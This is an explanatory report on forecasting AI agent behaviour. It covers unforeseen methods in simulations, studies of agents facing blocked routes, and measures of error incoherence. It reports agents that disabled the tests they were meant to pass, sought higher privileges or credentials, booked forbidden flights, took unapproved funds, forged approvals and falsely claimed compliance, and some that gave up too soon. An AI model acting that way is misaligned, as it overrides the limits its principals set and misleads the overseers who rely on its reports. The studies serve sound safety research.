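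Riding a box worked because the simulation let agents push themselves along even when they weren't on the ground. The designers wrote this rule without foreseeing what it made possible. When agents compete, each new method also changes which other methods are worth using, so the designers would have had no reason to list defences against box-riding until they knew it existed.

### Counting possible methods

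The number of methods that achieve a goal can grow quickly with the number of steps. Suppose an agent can take 30 different actions at each step. There are then 30⁴ = 810,000 possible sequences of four steps and 30⁸, or about 656 billion, of eight. If one sequence in a million achieves the goal, there is about one four-step method and there are about 656,000 eight-step methods. Someone who read one of the eight-step methods every minute without a break would need about 15 months to finish, and would first have to find them among the 656 billion sequences.

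The fraction of sequences that work probably won't stay at one in a million as the sequences get longer. In a delicate task, every extra step is another chance to go wrong. If only two of the 30 actions are right at each step, the fraction falls from about 1 in 51,000 at four steps to 1 in 2.6 billion at eight. In other tasks, many long sequences are short ones with pauses added. If one of the 30 actions is to wait, an agent can fit a four-step method into eight steps in 70 ways. These differ only in when the agent waits, so there is little reason to list them all.

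| Assumption | Workable sequences of four steps | Workable sequences of eight steps |
|---|---|---|
| One sequence in a million works | about 1 | about 656,000 |
| Two actions are right at each step | 16 | 256 |
| One four-step method, with waiting allowed | 1 | 70 |
| One action is right at each step | 1 | 1 |

The number of workable sequences rises in every row except the last, at a rate that depends heavily on the task. The calculation also treats all sequences alike, whereas a forecaster needs to list only those an agent might plausibly try. Go players narrow their options this way when they consider only a few of their 200 possible moves. This usually works well, but it is also why experts overlook moves like move 37.

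When an agent learns a new skill, more methods become possible. Going from 30 actions to 31 raises the number of four-step sequences by 14% and the number of eight-step sequences by 30%. If one in a million eight-step sequences works, the new skill adds about 197,000 workable methods of that length. The new skill may be a sequence of older actions that the agent could in principle already perform, but can now use as a single step in a longer plan. A list of methods that was complete at the start of a run may therefore be incomplete by the end.

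### Thirteen agents on an island

*Is this machine playing?* (Cloos, Norelli and colleagues, 2026) shows this happening with a current kind of agent. The researchers placed 13 copies of an agent called Eko on separate copies of a simulated island with hills, twelve cubes, a rock and a ring. Each agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and controlled a virtual body with six commands: move, jump, stop, pick up, place and throw. The researchers gave the agents no task, although the instructions described them as curious and easily bored. The agents spent 30 hours there. The island was reset every hour, but the agents kept their notes in text files.

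The MIT researchers had hidden one technique for the agents to discover, which was that throwing the rock hard enough created extra cubes. Almost all of the 13 agents found it. Six agents also discovered something the researchers hadn't known was possible. If an agent threw a block during a jump, the block gained some of the agent's speed and went much higher.

One agent's records show how it made the discovery. A block thrown straight up from the ground had reached 19.55 units, and the agent expected about 26 for a throw during a jump, but the block reached 32.24. The agent suspected that its own upward speed had been added to the block's. If so, a throw on the way down should reach a lower height than one from the ground, even though the block would start higher. It tried this, and the block reached only 16.27. An hour later it tested different delays between jumping and throwing, and the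 shortest delay it tried gave the best result, 43.95.

The explanation is a rule in the island's code that adds 35% of the thrower's velocity to any object thrown. The designers could read the rule, but they hadn't worked out what an agent could do with it.

The main difficulty here was recognising which sequence would work. Six commands make only 216 sequences of three, so the designers could have listed them all in an afternoon, including "pick up, jump, throw", without noticing that this one mattered. The list would also have left out the timing, which the method depended on. A complete list of methods is of little use to somebody who can't tell which ones work, and finding out whether an inventive method works usually requires testing it.

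Six discoveries in 13 runs is a rate of 46%, but with so few runs the true rate could easily be anywhere from about 23% to 71%. Cloos and colleagues also ran 13 agents on each of two weaker models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, for ten hours. None of these agents made the discovery, but three of the Opus agents had made it by that point. If the model made no difference, the chance that all three early discoveries would come from Opus agents would be about 3%. This suggests that more capable agents find more unforeseen methods, but the evidence covers only one technique on one island. Agents that are busy with a task and haven't been told to be curious might also explore much less.

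The agents' notes affected what they could do later. Cloos and colleagues gave each agent an hour to build as many towers of five cubes as possible. The island's twelve cubes were enough for only two towers, so building more required the rock technique. When the researchers deleted every mention of this technique from one agent's notes, its average fell from six towers to two. Another agent took 60 seconds to land a block on the highest peak, but 19 minutes after they deleted the mid-jump throw from its notes.

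Notes could also lead an agent to rule out methods. One agent had wrongly recorded that it couldn't reliably stack blocks by placing them, and it built taller towers after the researchers deleted that note. All of these agents ran on the same model, so someone who knew the model but hadn't read the notes would have missed important differences in what each agent could do.

The experiment is also a better test of whether observers share an agent's surprise. The mid-jump throw surprised both the agents and the designers, whereas the rock technique was new only to the agents, because the designers had put it there. Once an agent had written down the mid-jump throw, the technique was no longer creative by Simonton's formula, because the agent would think of it at once and knew that it worked. But someone watching this agent for the first time could still be surprised. So people's surprise is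 a poor guide to whether an agent has just invented something or is repeating what it learned earlier.

UNN's *AI agents were left alone without any tasks* quotes a cognitive scientist at Berkeley who thinks the paper doesn't establish that the agents were playing. The findings about methods don't depend on this, because the agents found the technique whether or not their exploration counts as play.

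### Evidence that agents mostly reuse known methods

Some research suggests that training adds fewer new methods than these examples imply. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) compared language models before and after reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer can check. It measured pass@k, the chance that a model solves a problem at least once in k attempts. It concluded that the original models already had all the reasoning paths of the trained models, and that training had reduced the range of problems the models could solve.

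Training can improve a model's average success rate while narrowing the range of problems it can solve. Suppose a model solves each of two problems in 1% of its attempts. If it makes 256 attempts at each problem, its chance of solving any given one at least once is 92%. Training then raises its success rate to 60% on the first problem and lowers it to zero on the second. Averaged across the two problems, its chance of success on a single attempt has risen from 1% to 30%, but its chance of succeeding at least once in 256 attempts has fallen from 92% to 50%.

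If training usually works this way, forecasters could sample the original model many times and list the methods it produces, and the trained model would be unlikely to use any others. But a language model gives some probability to every possible text, so every method is in a sense "already present" in the original model, however rare. A forecaster would need about three million samples to have a 95% chance of seeing a method that comes up once in a million attempts. Training could make such a method common, and it would look new to everyone.

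A later paper, *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026), found that training can extend the range of problems a model can solve. It used repeated sampling to find problems at or beyond the model's limit, gave the model guidance from a teacher on those problems, and then used reinforcement learning to consolidate what the model had learned. This improved results in three families of models, both with one attempt per problem and with 256. However, the new reasoning came from the teacher's guidance, so the result doesn't show that reinforcement learning can invent methods by itself.

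The hide-and-seek agents show that training can create new strategies, at least in a game that agents can play hundreds of millions of times. Language models usually get far fewer attempts at each problem, which may be why their training has more often strengthened existing methods. The Eko agents' models didn't change during the 30 hours. The agents learned about the mid-jump throw by testing it and writing down the result. So even if training never created a new strategy, an agent that can experiment could still find methods that nobody had seen the model produce.

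Language models can also give similar answers to the same open-ended prompt, which makes their ideas easier to anticipate. The Eko agents all started with the one-word prompt "Begin", and many of them stacked towers, climbed hills and laid out patterns on the ground. Two made a compass, two a clock face and two a heart. All but one recorded the same technique for jumping onto platforms. The exception spent 25 sessions in a row drawing figures with cubes and never stepped onto a platform. Somebody who had watched a few of the agents could have guessed the general kinds of things another would do, but not how it would spend its 30 hours. All 13 also had the same model and the same few objects, so they probably had more in common than agents from different companies would.

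When different agents come up with the same inventions, testing can reveal many of those inventions in advance. If each agent has a 46% chance of discovering the mid-jump throw, five 30-hour runs have a 95% chance of revealing it. For a technique that only one agent in 100 discovers, reaching the same 95% chance would take 299 runs.

Agents may also converge because one solution is better than the others. Sims and Krcah used different simulators, but both ended up with tall creatures that fell over. Lehman and colleagues include a category of anecdotes in which digital evolution arrived at solutions that biologists already knew from nature. Baker and colleagues found that their agents went through the stages of hide-and-seek fairly reliably if the training environments varied enough. In such cases, a method may be surprising the first time and easy to forecast afterwards. More capable agents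 should converge more strongly, because they are less likely to miss the best solution.

A capable agent's solution is easy to forecast only if one solution is clearly the best by whatever measure the agent is using. If a hundred methods work equally well, even a perfect agent could choose any of them, and a forecaster who knew all hundred would still face 6.64 bits of surprise. An obstacle that rules out the clearly best method can therefore make an easy forecast hard.

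## What agents do when the expected route is blocked

An agent that meets an obstacle can try again, look for another permitted route, stop and report the problem, or cross a limit. In 2026, several research groups set up obstacles and counted how often agents responded in each way. Their results help a lot in predicting which of these responses agents will choose and how often, but much less in predicting how agents will carry them out.

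### From the first failure to the last step

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied this sequence closely in *Knowing When to Stop*. They gave agents 102 bug-fixing tasks and introduced faults into the computing environment. Some faults disappeared when the agent retried, while others, such as missing permission to edit the source code, needed outside help. They tested eight models in 19,371 runs and ended any run that reached 80 steps.

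A single error isn't enough evidence for an agent to stop, because the fault may be temporary. For each lasting fault, the study therefore lists the further checks and recovery attempts that would establish what was wrong. A run's evidence point is the step at which it first meets this standard.

When a fault needed outside help, agents reached the evidence point in 98.6% of runs, after 7.5 steps on average. They then made about 39 more tool calls. Only 20% of runs ended within ten steps of the evidence point, and 34% continued until they hit the limit. The agents could have finished honestly at any time by submitting their work and marking it as unverified.

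In one run, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash took five steps to find out that it couldn't edit the source code. It kept retrying the edit, tried to gain higher privileges, and disabled the test it was supposed to pass. It was still working when it ran out of steps.

Chen and colleagues counted five kinds of unsafe request, all of which involved accessing credentials or tampering with the code's tests. About 3.9% of runs contained at least one, and all of these requests came after the evidence point. Some of this pattern is expected because most steps come after that point, but even in a run of 80 steps, about 9% come before it. If the timing were random, at least 15 of the roughly 166 runs with unsafe requests should have had one before that point, but none did.

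In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) found a similar order of events in other kinds of work. They confirmed 83 runs in which an agent took a shortcut to complete its task, usually against the rules. In 74 of these, the agent had tried the official route first. In 69, it had already opened the policy or another document that described the limit.

*Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (Jiang and Tang, 2026) describes an agent that had to get a traveller to Tokyo by 09:00 without using air travel, in a task that stressed urgency. The agent found that the fastest train would arrive five hours late and confirmed that no alternative would work. It then wrote that the policy against air travel led to failure and that it would book a flight "as an exception". Without the urgent wording, the agent also found no workable route, but it refused and explained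 that no permitted route was available.

Jiang and Tang call this rationalisation. The chain of thought shows that the agent still had the rule in its context, but not that its stated reason caused the decision. Nothing in the agent's opening plan suggested a flight, so a forecast based on that plan would have missed it, but someone following the run could have seen the risk grow as each permitted option failed.

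### Why training for completion favours persistence

Chen and colleagues attribute this persistence to training. Developers often train coding agents by reinforcement learning, rewarding changes to a program that pass the task's tests. Suppose the reward is 1 if the tests pass and 0 otherwise. An agent that stops to report an obstacle gets 0. If each attempt has a 2% chance of success, an agent that makes 40 more attempts has a 55% chance of getting 1. Training therefore makes the agent more likely to continue, which is the right behaviour when faults are temporary.

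Trainers could also reward honest reports, but the size of the reward is hard to choose. In this example, a report would have to earn more than 0.55 to be the better option. If every report earned 0.6, an agent would do best to report an obstacle on any task it had less than a 60% chance of completing, even if there was no obstacle. To avoid this, trainers would have to reward a report only when the route was closed, so they would need to know which training tasks were impossible.

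If the reward depends only on passing tests, an agent gets the same reward whether or not it broke a rule to pass them. If a task has no legitimate solution, only runs that break a rule get any reward, and training reinforces whatever those runs did. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (Bouke, 2026) quotes OpenAI as naming impossible tasks among the causes of a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked another company, although those tasks were part of an evaluation rather than training.

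This explanation is plausible, but none of these experiments tested it by training the same model in different ways. OpenAI presumably trained GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra to complete programming tasks too, yet neither model ever hit the step limit in the runs with lasting faults, so training for completion doesn't necessarily produce agents that never stop.

### Which conditions change the rate

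Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues designed seven workplace tasks, each with an official procedure and a shortcut. They made eight versions of each task to compare versions that differed in one condition, such as whether the official procedure worked or how much was at stake. Ten models attempted every version three times, for a total of 1,680 runs. The agents took the shortcut in 86 runs (5.1%), including 18 in which the rules permitted it.

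In one task, an agent had to keep a cloud service running despite a budget shortfall. It could reduce the service's resource use or request more money, but it wasn't allowed to take credits from another team without the finance department's approval. In the version where the official procedure couldn't solve the problem, the model GLM-5.1 took 500 credits from another team and wrote that finance would sort out the accounts later. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished.

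For *Unfinished-Bench*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) invented seven organisations and wrote 97 scenarios in which an agent could fully achieve the user's goal only by breaking a rule, so it had to stop short to comply. The people who could approve an exception were away, and the agent had no way to contact them. In one version of each scenario, the user stated the rule in the instructions. In another, the rule appeared only in an internal document that the agent would find while working.

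The researchers tested 12 open models in 13,968 runs, with and without encouragement to persist. Encouraged agents received opening instructions to see the task through and, if they stopped, up to six automatic messages telling them to keep going. In one run, Google's Gemma 4 12B had to pay out a research grant that still needed a second signature. It stopped and reported the missing signature, but after the second automatic message it used an emergency option that the rules reserved for a different situation. When the user had stated the same rule, the model still refused to pay after all six messages.

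During long tasks, agent software often replaces earlier messages with a summary to save space. *The Missing Boundary* (Ying, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents with summaries written to keep the goal but leave out the limits on what the agent was allowed to do. The study also varied whether the task was urgent and whether the agent had a forbidden action available. Five models worked in 16 areas, including email, refunds and databases, for a total of 1,800 runs. A permitted route to the goal stayed open throughout, so this isn't strictly a test of blocked routes.

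The table compares rates only within each experiment, because each group of researchers used different models and counted different things as violations.

| Change in conditions | Experiment | Rate before | Rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| The official route stops working | Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues | 1.9% | 17.6% |
| The stakes become critical, but the official route works | Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues | 1.9% | 1.9% |
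| The rule moves from the user's instructions to a document | Lee and colleagues | 4.7% | 32.2% |
| The agent gets encouragement to persist, with the rule in a document | Lee and colleagues | 32.2% | 43.6% |
| The summary leaves out the limits | Ying and colleagues | 0% | 62% |
| The task becomes urgent, with the limits already missing | Ying and colleagues | 49.3% | 60.7% |

Closing the official route made agents about nine times as likely to take the shortcut, while raising the stakes with the route open made no difference. Urgent wording did change the agent's decision in the Tokyo example, but that agent had no permitted option left. Urgency may matter mainly when something else already makes a violation likely. This would also fit the results in the last row of the table, although the effect there varied between models and one of the five crossed limits slightly less often under pressure.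 Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues didn't combine high stakes with a closed route, so their experiment can't show whether this is right.

To measure the effect of missing limits, the study compared two sets of 250 runs with the same tasks, models and available actions. Agents crossed a limit in 62% of the runs in which the summary left out the limits and in none of those in which the limits stayed in view. Agents also crossed no limits in 100 runs with summaries that kept them, so shortening the history did not itself cause the violations. However, in an earlier part of the study, which covered six other areas of work, agents with all their limits in view still crossed a limit in 9.3% of the runs that offered a forbidden action.

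When agents broke a rule in tests by Lee and colleagues, most still had the rule in their context and so broke it knowingly. Among agents encouraged to persist, 98.3% of violations of a document's rule came after the agent's tools had displayed the rule. In 87 of a sample of 98 such runs, the agent wrote the rule down before acting. The agents most often gave the user's goal as their reason for overriding the rule. They may treat a user's instructions as more binding than a document, even when both contain the same rule.

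Agents don't reliably report whether they broke a rule. Lee and colleagues used another model to classify 178 final reports written after violations. It found claims of having followed the rule in 12 of the 20 reports by Gemma 4 26B and in none of the ten by Qwen 3.8 27B. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues also found false claims, such as a report that described an unauthorised transfer as approved by finance. They caution that a false claim doesn't establish that the agent meant to deceive anyone.

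### A permitted way to stop

An earlier study, ImpossibleBench (2025), also suggested that agents cheat less when they can hand a task back. Its programming tasks had tests that contradicted the written specification, so an agent could pass only by violating the specification. Bouke reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 cheated 54% of the time on one set of these tasks, but only 9% of the time when it could flag a task for a person. He adds that this could be because the model stopped before it started cheating, or because the option made it less inclined to cheat.

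Chen and colleagues tested a similar option on a larger scale by repeating every run with a tool for handing the task to a person. They told the agents to use it for lasting faults that they couldn't fix themselves. When a fault needed outside help, the share of runs that hit the step limit fell from 34% to 6.7%, and the share with unsafe requests fell from 3.9% to 0.7%. Agents reached the evidence point just as early as before, so the improvement came from what they did afterwards. Because the agents received the tool and the instructions together, the experiment can't show how much the tool itself helped.

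Models responded very differently. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 hit the step limit 73 percentage points less often when it had the tool. Qwen3-Coder 30B used the tool in only 20% of the runs with lasting faults, and usually submitted unverified work instead. The researchers then gave this model automatic reminders whenever its record showed signs of a lasting fault. On a new set of tasks, it asked for help in 43% of such runs with the reminders, up from 16% without them. When a script then removed the fault, the model's success rate on repairs rose from 7.6% to 21.8%.

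An easy way to stop can also make agents give up too soon. In ten runs with the tool, nine of them by GPT-5.6 Terra, agents handed over a task even though the fault would have cleared after two failed calls. Terra's success rate on tasks with temporary faults fell from 70.1% to 63.7%. Trainers face the same difficulty when they reward reports, because an agent should stop only when the route is closed.

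In a small follow-up with two Gemini models, Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues also tested giving agents a permitted way to report an obstacle. With the official route closed, the agents took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs, but in only 4 of 18 when they could file a report instead. Reminding them of the policy or stating the limit in the prompt also reduced the number to 4. Most of the remaining cases were in the budget task, where a transfer solved the problem at once.

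### Stronger and weaker models

Jiang and Tang argue that better reasoning makes violations worse, because stronger models are better at making excuses. They measured the share of constraints that each agent satisfied under low and high pressure. For OpenAI's GPT-4o, this share fell from 71% to 55%, while the rate at which it achieved its goals rose from 61% to 69%. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had the largest fall in compliance, from 69% to 47%. The smaller Qwen3-8B fell from 43% to 32%.

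These figures support a weaker conclusion. GPT-4o started with higher compliance than Qwen3-8B, and under high pressure it still satisfied more constraints than Qwen3-8B did under low pressure. Both models lost a little under a quarter of their initial compliance. Llama-3-70B's compliance fell only from 43% to 40%, although it achieved its goals far more often than Qwen3-8B. All five models are also now old.

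Newer models don't follow a simple pattern either. In the experiment by Lee and colleagues, larger models sometimes broke more rules than smaller ones from the same family. When the rule was in a document and the model was encouraged to persist, the violation rate was 72% for Gemma 4 12B and 81% for Gemma 4 31B, but 5.2% for GLM 5.3 Flash and 1.0% for the full GLM 5.3. Inability doesn't explain GLM 5.3's low rate, because it carried out the same kinds of action in 94% of runs in which they were allowed. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b did so in only 64%, so some of its compliance probably came from failing to do the task.

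Chen and colleagues' results were equally mixed when faults were lasting and agents had no handover tool. Gemini 3.5 Flash made unsafe requests in 18% of runs, compared with 4.2% for the stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro. GPT-5.6 Sol fixed more bugs than GPT-5.6 Terra under normal conditions but made unsafe requests in 4.1% of runs, compared with about 0.4% for Terra. The two Qwen3-Coder models, which were the weakest at fixing bugs, made no unsafe requests.

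A model's developer may matter more than its capability. In the experiment by Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues, two Gemini models took 57 of the 86 shortcuts, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 took none in 168 runs each. A model with a true rate of about 2% could still take none in 168 runs, and the researchers caution against generalising from these two models to a whole family. A forecaster would do better to test the particular model than to infer its rate from its capability.

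### Why the rate depends on the number of attempts

A violation rate also depends on how long the agent keeps trying. Bouke models a run as a series of attempts. Each attempt has a probability s of completing the task by permitted means, a probability g of ending in a safe stop, and a probability e of crossing a limit. If none of these happens, the agent tries again. Suppose the probabilities stay constant and h = s + g + e. The chance that the agent crosses a limit within K attempts is then

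F(K) = (e/h) × [1 − (1 − h)^K]

Here e/h is the share of endings in which the agent crosses a limit, and the part in square brackets is the chance that the run has ended by attempt K.

Take an impossible task, so that s = 0, and an agent with a 1% chance of crossing a limit at each attempt.

| Chance of a safe stop at each attempt | Crosses a limit within 10 attempts | Within 80 attempts | With no limit on attempts |
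|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9.6% | 55.2% | 100% |
| 2% | 8.8% | 30.4% | 33.3% |
| 20% | 4.3% | 4.8% | 4.8% |

In a test of ten attempts, an agent that never stops is hard to distinguish from one that stops 2% of the time. Over 80 attempts, the agent that never stops is almost twice as likely to cross a limit. A short test can therefore miss much of the benefit of stopping safely and make a persistent agent seem safer than it will be on a long task.

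Real probabilities change during a run, which makes short tests even less informative. Chen and colleagues found no unsafe requests before the evidence point, so ending every run after five steps would probably have hidden nearly all of them. Agents also make more attempts when encouraged to persist. In the experiment by Lee and colleagues, this encouragement raised the median number of tool calls from 22 to 41, which may explain some of the extra violations. But in half of the runs where the agent broke a rule only with this encouragement, it did so before any automatic message arrived, so the messages can't account for all of the increase in violations.

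The probability e is the chance that the agent tries to cross a limit multiplied by the chance that the environment lets it. In one experiment that Bouke cites, a model attempted prohibited actions in 82% of runs but carried them out in only 41%. Better security could reduce the second figure without changing the agent's behaviour. Measured rates therefore depend on what a study counts. Chen and colleagues included requests that the system refused, whereas Ying and colleagues counted only actions that took effect.

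Bouke examined 102 evaluations of agents and found that only 20 recorded safe stops and violations as separate outcomes. None reported everything needed to estimate how the risk develops over a run, so forecasters usually can't convert a published rate into a rate for longer runs. Some violations are also too rare to appear in tests, which is a separate problem.

### Forecasting a known option

Past rates can be a good guide when conditions are similar, as a rough comparison of the two main parts of the study by Ying and colleagues suggests. In the first six areas of work, agents crossed a limit in 60.7% of runs when the task was urgent, the limits were missing and a forbidden action was available. The rate was nearly the same, 62%, in ten new areas.

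The forecast would have been less accurate for individual models and tasks. Predicting that each model would keep its earlier rate would have given an average error of about 10 percentage points. Rates in the new areas ranged from 20% for granting access rights to 100% for reversing a software release, so predicting 60.7% for every area would have been wrong by 21 points on average. The same researchers designed both sets of tasks, so the two sets were probably more alike than tasks from two real workplaces would be.

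These forecasts are about whether agents will take an option that the researchers already know about, which is close to a yes-or-no choice. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues put a shortcut in every task, and Ying and colleagues provided the forbidden action as a tool. Many of the tasks by Lee and colleagues include an emergency option that the agent isn't allowed to use. In the Tokyo example, booking a flight was the obvious alternative to the train.

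Planting a shortcut makes results easy to score and lets researchers compare models fairly. But it can make the measured rate of violations too high, because an agent may break a rule more often when somebody has left a convenient way to do so, or too low, because the agent may invent a violation that the scoring doesn't cover. Ying and colleagues found a zero rate when no forbidden action was available, but the design guaranteed this, since agents can't carry out an action that the simulation doesn't contain.

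Two of the experiments provide some evidence about methods that the researchers had not planted. Chen and colleagues offered the agents no shortcut, so those that made unsafe requests had to think of them. But they counted only the five kinds of unsafe request they had listed beforehand, so their 3.9% would exclude any other kind. Lee and colleagues counted a violation if the protected item had changed, so they could detect it however the agent caused it. In the 178 violations they examined closely, agents used the emergency option only 63 times.

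Most of the other 115 weren't especially inventive. In 37, for example, the agent broke the rule by mistake or while running what it regarded as a test. Lee and colleagues found that some agents went beyond the expected routes, including one that recorded an approval nobody had given, but they don't report how often this happened. Forging an approval is a familiar kind of misconduct, so a forecaster could have listed it as a risk without knowing which record the agent would falsify or how.

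### The comparison with strain theory

In 1938, the American sociologist Robert Merton argued that people are more likely to break rules when their society puts great emphasis on a goal but gives them too few legitimate ways to reach it. Criminologists call this strain theory. One response, which Merton called "innovation", is to keep the goal but pursue it by other means. Richard Cloward and Lloyd Ohlin later added that this also requires access to illegitimate means.

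Lemieux and Abouzeid (2026), in *Deviant Machines*, apply this theory to AI agents. They claim only that the situations have the same structure, not that agents feel frustration. The experiments support part of the comparison. Agents took forbidden shortcuts more often when the official route stopped working, and encouragement to finish the task increased violations. Raising the stakes had no effect while the official route was open. This also fits the theory, in which pressure matters mostly when legitimate means are lacking.

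The comparison with strain theory fits the study by Ying and colleagues less well. Their agents crossed limits in 62% of runs even though a permitted route was open, because the limits were missing from their context. People also break rules they don't know about, but strain theory doesn't explain those cases. A blocked route therefore makes violations more likely, but they can happen without one. Reinforcement learning is also a more direct explanation of persistence than a theory about society.

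Lemieux and Abouzeid derive three remedies from strain theory: giving people or agents goals they can achieve, giving them a permitted way out, and restricting access to illegitimate means. The experiments on handing a task back support the second remedy, and blocking a forbidden action obviously prevents an agent from taking it. But these remedies would make sense without the comparison to human crime. The comparison is useful mainly because it directs attention to the agent's situation, which developers can often change more easily than the model.

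The theory is less useful for predicting what an agent will do at an obstacle. Lemieux and Abouzeid use "innovation" for any route an agent takes in place of the blocked one, including a safe stop, so predicting that an agent will innovate covers both the response its developers want most and the one they fear. Innovation in Merton's sense also doesn't have to be original. A thief who uses an old trick to get money is innovating, and so is an agent that takes a planted shortcut the researchers knew about before the run began.

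## Whether behaviour becomes less regular as models improve

The experiments with blocked tasks found no simple relationship between how capable a model is and how often it breaks rules. Newer agents also tend to have more users, longer tasks and less supervision than older ones. Each of these differences could produce more surprises even if the models behaved as before, so the growing number of reported incidents is not clear support for the common expectation that agents become harder to predict as they improve.

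An agent's behaviour can be perfectly regular and still be hard to predict. A chess program that uses no randomness always plays the same move in the same position, but a weaker player who sees the position for the first time still can't name the move. This is the problem of Vingean uncertainty. Repeated runs instead measure consistency, which is how far an agent does the same thing each time it attempts the same task. A forecaster can learn more from watching a consistent agent, because its earlier runs are a good guide to the next one.

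### More surprises from the same model

Suppose an agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance at each step of proposing an action its user would not expect, and a person who reviews every step stops 90% of these actions. An unexpected action then takes effect once in 10,000 steps on average. The table shows what happens when one condition changes and the model stays the same.

| Change | Runs with an unexpected action |
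|---|---|
| None (1,000 runs of 20 steps, with approval) | 2 |
| Ten times as many runs | 20 |
| Ten times as many steps in each run | 20 |
| Nobody approves the steps | 20 |
| Ten agents work on each task, taking 20 steps each | 20 |

The last figure, 20, assumes that the agents act independently. In practice they can react to one another, and the number of pairs grows much faster than the number of agents. Ten agents form 45 pairs, and a hundred form 4,950. The true figure could therefore be higher, or it could be lower if the agents catch one another's mistakes.

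Models can become more regular while the total number of surprises rises. Suppose a new model proposes unexpected actions half as often per step as the old one, and people respond by using it ten times as much, on tasks ten times as long. If the old model took unexpected actions in 2 runs, the new one would take them in about 100.

Capability is partly responsible for this increase, because people wouldn't give a weaker agent such long tasks. A company deciding whether to give a new agent longer tasks should count these extra surprises, but a researcher studying whether capability itself makes behaviour less regular should exclude them by comparing models on the same tasks, with the same supervision and a similar number of steps.

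### Consistent mistakes and scattered ones

In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) made comparisons of this kind to find out whether AI models fail in the same way each time, as they would if they consistently pursued a wrong goal, or in ways that no single goal can explain. The title refers to a 2023 theory by Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, one of the researchers, that more intelligent beings behave less coherently.

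The study divides a model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one. Variance is how much its individual answers scatter around that average. Statisticians usually estimate both by training a model several times, but here the researchers trained nothing again and gave the same model the same task repeatedly. Their main measure is the share of the error that comes from scatter:

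error incoherence = variance / error

It is 0 if the model always makes the same mistake, and 1 if its answers are right on average and all of its error comes from variation among them.

In the summer of 2025, the researchers tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and several sizes of the open model Qwen3. Newer models have since overtaken all of these. The models answered multiple-choice questions from GPQA, which tests scientific reasoning, and MMLU, which tests general knowledge. They also worked on the 500 bug-fixing tasks in SWE-bench Verified and answered questions about their own attitudes, such as whether they would accept being disconnected. The researchers generally collected at least 30 attempts at each question or task.

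Error incoherence rose as models reasoned for longer or, in the bug-fixing tasks, took more actions. Difficulty could explain this, since models reason for longer about harder questions and get more of them wrong. The researchers therefore compared attempts at the same question that were above and below the median length. The longer attempts were about as accurate as the shorter ones but substantially more incoherent. Splitting the bug-fixing runs by number of actions gave a similar result. Since accuracy was nearly equal, the higher incoherence means that failures were less concentrated on the same tasks or the same wrong answers.

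None of this shows that long reasoning causes scattered errors. Critics of the study suggested that on some questions a short argument can support only one or two of the answers, while a longer argument can make several seem plausible. The extra scatter would then reflect the questions more than the models. When Hägele and colleagues made models reason for longer by raising a setting called the reasoning budget, incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. Long reasoning may therefore be mainly a symptom of difficulty with the task. Forecasters can still expect failures to be less regular on tasks where an agent's earlier runs were long.

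The results for model size were mixed. On the easiest MMLU questions, the errors of larger Qwen3 models were less incoherent than those of smaller ones. On the hardest questions, incoherence stayed level or rose with size, although the trend was noisy. It also tended to rise with size on the hardest questions in Google's Gemma 3 models, but not in Meta's Llama 3 models. Across the Qwen3 family, reasoning length predicted incoherence better than model size did.

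Two other parts of the study found that incoherence rose with size or intelligence, but neither is strong evidence about current agents. In one, the researchers trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function. Larger models finished closer to the lowest point, and their bias fell much faster than their variance. The largest of these models had about 5 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network), compared with 32 billion for the largest Qwen3 model in the study. The other part was Sohl-Dickstein's 2023 survey, in which five people ranked 60 animals, people, organisations and AI models by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence. The second group tended to rank entities as less coherent if the first group had ranked them as more intelligent. The coherence rankings are only six people's judgements,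 and those people may have found it easier to name the goal of an insect than that of a government.

### How a better model can score as less coherent

The measure describes what a model's errors are like, not how many it makes, so it can produce surprising comparisons. For a question with five possible answers, the right answer can be written as a list with 1 for the correct option and 0 for the rest. The model's answer is a similar list, with 1 for the option it chose. The error of one attempt is the sum of the squared differences between the two lists, which is 0 for a right answer and 2 for a wrong one. The study mostly used a logarithmic measure of error, but squared error gave similar results and is easier to follow.

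Model A is right 60% of the time and gives the same wrong answer the other 40%. Its average error is 0.4 × 2 = 0.80. Its average answer puts 0.6 on the right option and 0.4 on the wrong one, so its squared bias is 0.4² + 0.4² = 0.32. The remaining 0.48 is variance, so its error incoherence is 0.48 / 0.80 = 0.60.

Model B is right 90% of the time and spreads its mistakes evenly over the four wrong answers. Its average error is 0.1 × 2 = 0.20. Averaged over its responses, it puts 0.9 on the right answer and 0.025 on each wrong answer, so its squared bias is 0.1² + 4 × 0.025² = 0.0125. Its variance is 0.1875, and its error incoherence is about 0.94.

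| Model | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: right 60% of the time, one fixed mistake | 0.80 | 0.32 | 0.48 | 0.60 |
| B: right 90% of the time, mistakes spread over four answers | 0.20 | 0.0125 | 0.1875 | 0.94 |
| C: always gives the same wrong answer | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0 | 0 |

B's answers vary much less than A's and are easier to forecast, yet B is more incoherent. For someone who knew these percentages, the average surprise would be 0.67 bits from B's answer and 0.97 bits from A's. A is easier to forecast only after it has failed, because its wrong answer is always the same, while B's could be any of four. Error incoherence therefore measures how predictable a model's failures are once they happen, so a model as useless as C gets a perfect score. It doesn't measure how predictable the model is overall.

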